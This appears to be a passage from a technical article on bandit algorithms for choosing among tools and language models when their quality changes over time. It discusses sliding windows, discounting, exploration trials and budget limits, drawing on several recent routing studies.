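The formulas require knowing the number of changes in advance, whereas algorithms with resets try to detect the changes. CUSUM-UCB, one such algorithm, clears only the history of the option that seems to have changed. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) combines UCB with a different change test. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) lists ADSWITCH among the algorithms with a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the number of changes.

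Algorithms that count the whole history can do very badly after a single change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) gives an example for a rule that usually picks the option with the best average and occasionally tries one at random. One option always gives a reward of ½, while the other gives 0 at first and 1 from about halfway. The second option's average reaches ½ only when its record has as many 1s as 0s, but random trials collect the 1s no faster than they collected the 0s. In the worst case, the rule loses at least one eighth of the maximum possible reward of *T*, however often it tries options at random.

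A window prevents this, but at a price. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that with *K* options and at most one change, sliding-window UCB can lose at least

(1/20) × min(*T*, (*K* ln *T*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3)),

whatever the length of the window. A short window keeps forgetting which of two similar options is better, and a long one keeps the algorithm on an option that has become worse. Other algorithms have a guarantee for the same problem that grows only with about the square root of *T*.

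This is consistent with the older guarantees for sliding-window UCB, which also grow with about the square root of *T*, because the two analyses make different assumptions. The older one keeps the gap between the options fixed as *T* grows, whereas Mendelson and Tadmor let it shrink until the options are very hard to tell apart. The older analysis better fits an operator whose tools differ by ten percentage points. Even the new bound is small at ordinary scales. For two tools and 10,000 calls, the worst-case loss is at least about 61 successes, or 0.6% of the calls.

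No algorithm can perform best when tools are stable and also recover quickly from every change. The 2008 analysis shows that if a rule's regret grows only with the logarithm of *T* when nothing changes, its regret must be at least about *T*/log *T* in some cases with changes.

Some model routers have guarantees that don't cover changes to the models themselves. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues) proves that average regret shrinks over time for a router that counts all its past results. The proof assumes that, for each model, the relation between a prompt and the user's satisfaction stays the same. It allows the conversation to change in any way, but an unannounced update to one of the models breaks the assumption.

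### When some recency bias does no lasting harm

Giving recent results extra weight doesn't always cause a permanent loss. *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems* (Melo, 2025) proves that a choice rule with recency bias can still have average regret that shrinks to zero. Melo connects this rule to a known algorithm that, in its usual form, adds the latest payoff a second time to the running total of all payoffs. That extra payoff matters less as the total grows.

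With a fixed window of 25 results per tool, a selector keeps picking B about 16% of the time however long the tools stay stable, so its average loss stays at 1.6 successes per 100 calls.

Two of Melo's assumptions limit how far the result applies to tool selection. The rule uses the reward that every option would have given, which a tool selector normally can't observe. Melo also measures regret against the best *single* option over the whole period. If tool A succeeds on 90% of calls in the first half and 50% in the second, and tool B on 80% throughout, B is the best single option. Switching from A to B halfway would achieve 85%, so a selector could have no regret by this measure and still miss much of the benefit of switching.

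Recent results also deserve extra weight if candidates improve with use. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2025) studies options whose expected payoff never falls and may rise each time the algorithm picks them, such as learning algorithms that train on each call. Early results understate how good such an option will become. The paper's version of Thompson sampling can start with a fixed number of forced trials of each option. It then draws each option's value from a Beta distribution with parameters *S* + 1 and *N* − *S* + 1, where *S* is the number of its successes and *N* the number of its calls, both counted in the recent window.

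The problem's difficulty depends on the number of times the algorithm must use the best option before that option's average so far exceeds the average any rival would reach over the whole period. If this number is large, the best option looks poor for a long time. Fiandri and colleagues prove regret bounds that depend on this number, both with and without a window. The bounds don't cover an ordinary search service, which can break and doesn't improve because one customer calls it. They are a much better fit for a model that learns from its own past calls, as long as an update never makes it worse.

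### Routers that learn from recent results

Three designs from 2026 apply these ideas to tools and models. They differ in what past data they discard, and their tests suggest that window length is often not the most important choice.

Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, built a router for providers of the same service, such as three web search tools. It keeps two separate records. A moving average with fading weights tracks how long each provider takes, and a sliding window of past results is used to predict the quality of its answer to a given query. The score is

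predicted quality / (1 + average time / reference time),

plus a bonus for uncertainty. A useless answer scores close to zero however fast it arrives. If the router instead subtracts a penalty for time, speed can make up for poor quality. Chu and colleagues give the example of a score with 40% weight on quality and 60% on time, where an instant provider with quality 0.1 beats a slow one with quality 0.65.

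In simulations based on stored answers and measured delays, the router chose among the three search tools with an average delay of 431 milliseconds and an F1 score of 0.583. F1 measures how well an answer's words match the correct answer. Sliding-window UCB scored 2.2 points lower. On a set of yes-or-no questions called StrategyQA, the new router's lead averaged 17.5 points. Most of this gap came from how much weight the older algorithm gave to speed, rather than how much past performance it counted. That weight led it to choose a fast provider with only 12% accuracy. When Chu and colleagues gave quality 90% of the weight, the lead shrank to 3.3 points.

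The same study simulated a lasting outage at one provider. When the program could retry a failed call with another provider, always trying the preferred provider first scored 0.400, against 0.304 for the new router and 0.295 for sliding-window UCB. Without retries, always using the preferred provider scored 0.134, and the two learning routers scored about 0.25. For tools that fail with a clear error, retrying elsewhere may therefore help more than a well-tuned window, but it doesn't help with wrong answers that look right.

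*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) uses fading weights to choose among language models under a limit on average cost. The router multiplies each past result's weight by γ = 0.997 with every new request, including requests sent to other models, so a result loses half its weight after about 231 requests.

Taberner-Miller offers a useful way to choose γ. Suppose that a model's old record is worth *n* results and that the router then uses this model for the next *T* requests. The old record's weight shrinks to *n*γ^*T*, while the new results together weigh (1 − γ^*T*)/(1 − γ). The two are equal after

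*T* = ln(1 + *n*(1 − γ)) / (−ln γ)

requests. With *n* = 1,164 and γ = 0.997, this is 500. An operator can start from the slowest acceptable reaction and work back to the settings. Tuning on stable data alone won't find them. When Taberner-Miller did this, the best setting was no forgetting at all, because old data only help if nothing changes. Adding a simulated failure to the tuning data led to γ = 0.997, which cost about 0.08% of the performance on stable data.

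In the main test, Mistral Large, one of three models, fell in quality score from about 0.92 to 0.75 for 608 requests, with no change in price and no error messages. At a moderate budget, the router reduced this model's share of requests from 71% to 50%. After the quality recovered, the share rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests. The test had no version with the same budget control but no forgetting, so it doesn't show how much of the response came from the fading weights. The test was also a simulation in which the router received an exact quality score after every request. Real feedback would be noisier and often late or missing.

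*BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026), the third design, chooses which of four models should write the next program in a search for better solutions to hard planning problems. Only the best program counts, so it ranks models mainly by their highest scores, which never expire. A model also earns credit when another model improves on its program, but only recent credit of this kind counts.

On three problems, where lower scores are better, Ballad averaged 6.134, ordinary UCB 6.243, sliding-window UCB 6.314 and random choice 6.378. UCB did no better with only recent results than with the full history, and removing the windowed credit from Ballad raised its score only to 6.159. With three runs per method and standard deviations of up to 0.36, none of these differences is reliable. Ballad cost about 65% less on average than always using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most expensive model. But most of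 that saving was available without learning, since the cheaper Flash-Lite did nearly as well on its own and cost less than Ballad on average.

### Records that stop growing

If a run of good luck makes a poor tool look good, the selector calls it more often, and the new results soon correct the mistake. The mistake can last when bad luck makes a good tool look poor, because the selector may stop calling it, as in the earlier example of a rule that abandons tool A after one unlucky call.

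How long a selector stays away from an option it has left depends on how much past performance it counts. Suppose it always picks the option with the best average and leaves A after 19 successes in A's last 25 calls, or 76%. If it counts B's whole history, B's average settles near 80% and the selector may never return to A. If it counts only B's last 25 results, their average is below 76% about 22% of the time, so the selector will probably go back soon. Short windows help here, but only because B sometimes looks bad by chance.

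With a window measured in hours, A's record instead becomes empty. If the software treats an empty record as a success rate of zero, A can't rank first. Requiring a minimum number of recent results, such as 20, makes this worse unless the operator also schedules trials, because the selector will never rank a tool it has stopped calling.

List order can cause the same imbalance before any tool has failed. A selector that picks the first of two identical tools 86% of the time, like the small OpenAI models in Wang's test, will have about 860 results for the first tool and 140 for the second after 1,000 calls. If both succeed on 90% of calls, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the first and 5 for the second. A selector that penalizes tools with fewer results will then prefer the first, even though the tools are identical, and a minimum of 200 results would exclude the second.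 Shuffling the list from the start gives both tools a similar number of calls and results.

Verma and colleagues try to correct for unequal use by dividing a model's recent credit by the logarithm of its number of calls, but this correction is weak. Suppose two models write equally useful programs and earn credit in proportion to their calls. A model with 1,000 calls earns 100 times as much credit as one with 10, and the division only reduces this advantage to about 33 times. Dividing by the number of calls would remove the advantage, but a model with one lucky call would then look excellent.

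Even two long records may not be comparable if the candidates handled different tasks. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, and a cheap model on 90% and 40%. If a router sends the cheap model only easy questions, and four out of five of the strong model's questions are hard, the cheap model's recorded success rate will be 90% and the strong model's 75%. Keeping a separate record for each kind of task, as in *Agent-as-a-Router*, reduces this problem but leaves fewer results in each record.

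### Paying for new evidence

The simplest way to keep records up to date is to send a fixed share of calls to candidates the selector would not have picked. If 5% of calls go to B while A is better, the trials cause 5 extra failures per 1,000 calls. If A's success rate has fallen to 50% and the selector has moved to B, trials of A cause 15 extra failures per 1,000 calls.

With these trials, a selector returns to a recovered tool much more slowly than it left. With a window of 25, A's expected average falls below 80% after 7 bad calls. When A later returns to 90%, it takes 19 new results to bring the expected average back above 80%. At one trial in 20 calls, this takes 380 calls and causes about 36 extra failures. With a window of 100, it takes 76 trials, or 1,520 calls, and causes about 144 extra failures. This slow return may help explain why Mistral Large regained so little of its share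 in Taberner-Miller's test. Doubling the share of trials halves the wait but doubles the ongoing burden of running them.

If a provider announces a fix, an operator can find out whether it worked sooner by running 20 trials in a row than by running one trial in every 20 calls. For tools that only look something up, the software can send the same request to both the preferred tool and the one on trial, and use the preferred tool's answer. The trial then adds the price of a call but causes no failures. This doesn't work for tools that send emails or make payments, because both calls would take effect.

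A selector can base how often it tests a tool on its uncertainty about that tool, instead of following a fixed schedule. Thompson sampling does this by drawing a possible success rate for each tool and calling the tool with the highest draw. For a tool with no record, it draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If A has 9 successes in its last 10 calls and B has no recent results, B gets the next call with a probability of 1/6. If A has 90 successes in 100 calls, that probability falls to about 11%. Once B has some results, its share of calls depends on how good they are, whereas a fixed schedule would keep testing B at the same rate even if every trial failed.

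ParetoBandit becomes more uncertain about a model each time a request goes to a different one. Without a limit, this would eventually force the router to try an expensive model regardless of price, so Taberner-Miller caps the increase in variance at a factor of 200, which limits the exploration bonus to about 14 times its usual size. A new model also gets 20 compulsory trials. In the simulations, the router was steadily using a good, cheap new model within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, and it rejected a bad one every time.

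Combining forgetting with an uncertainty bonus can lead to overspending, because as a model's past results lose weight, its estimated performance becomes uncertain again and the router gives it new trials. In the tests of changing prices, a version of the router with forgetting but no budget control spent 2.62 times its target at the tightest budget, even before any price changed, compared with 1.07 times for a version without forgetting. After a temporary price cut for the most expensive model ended, the version with forgetting spent 5.5 times its target. The complete router, with both forgetting and budget control, stayed within about 4% of the limit. An operator who shortens the window or adds an uncertainty bonus should therefore limit spending on the extra trials.
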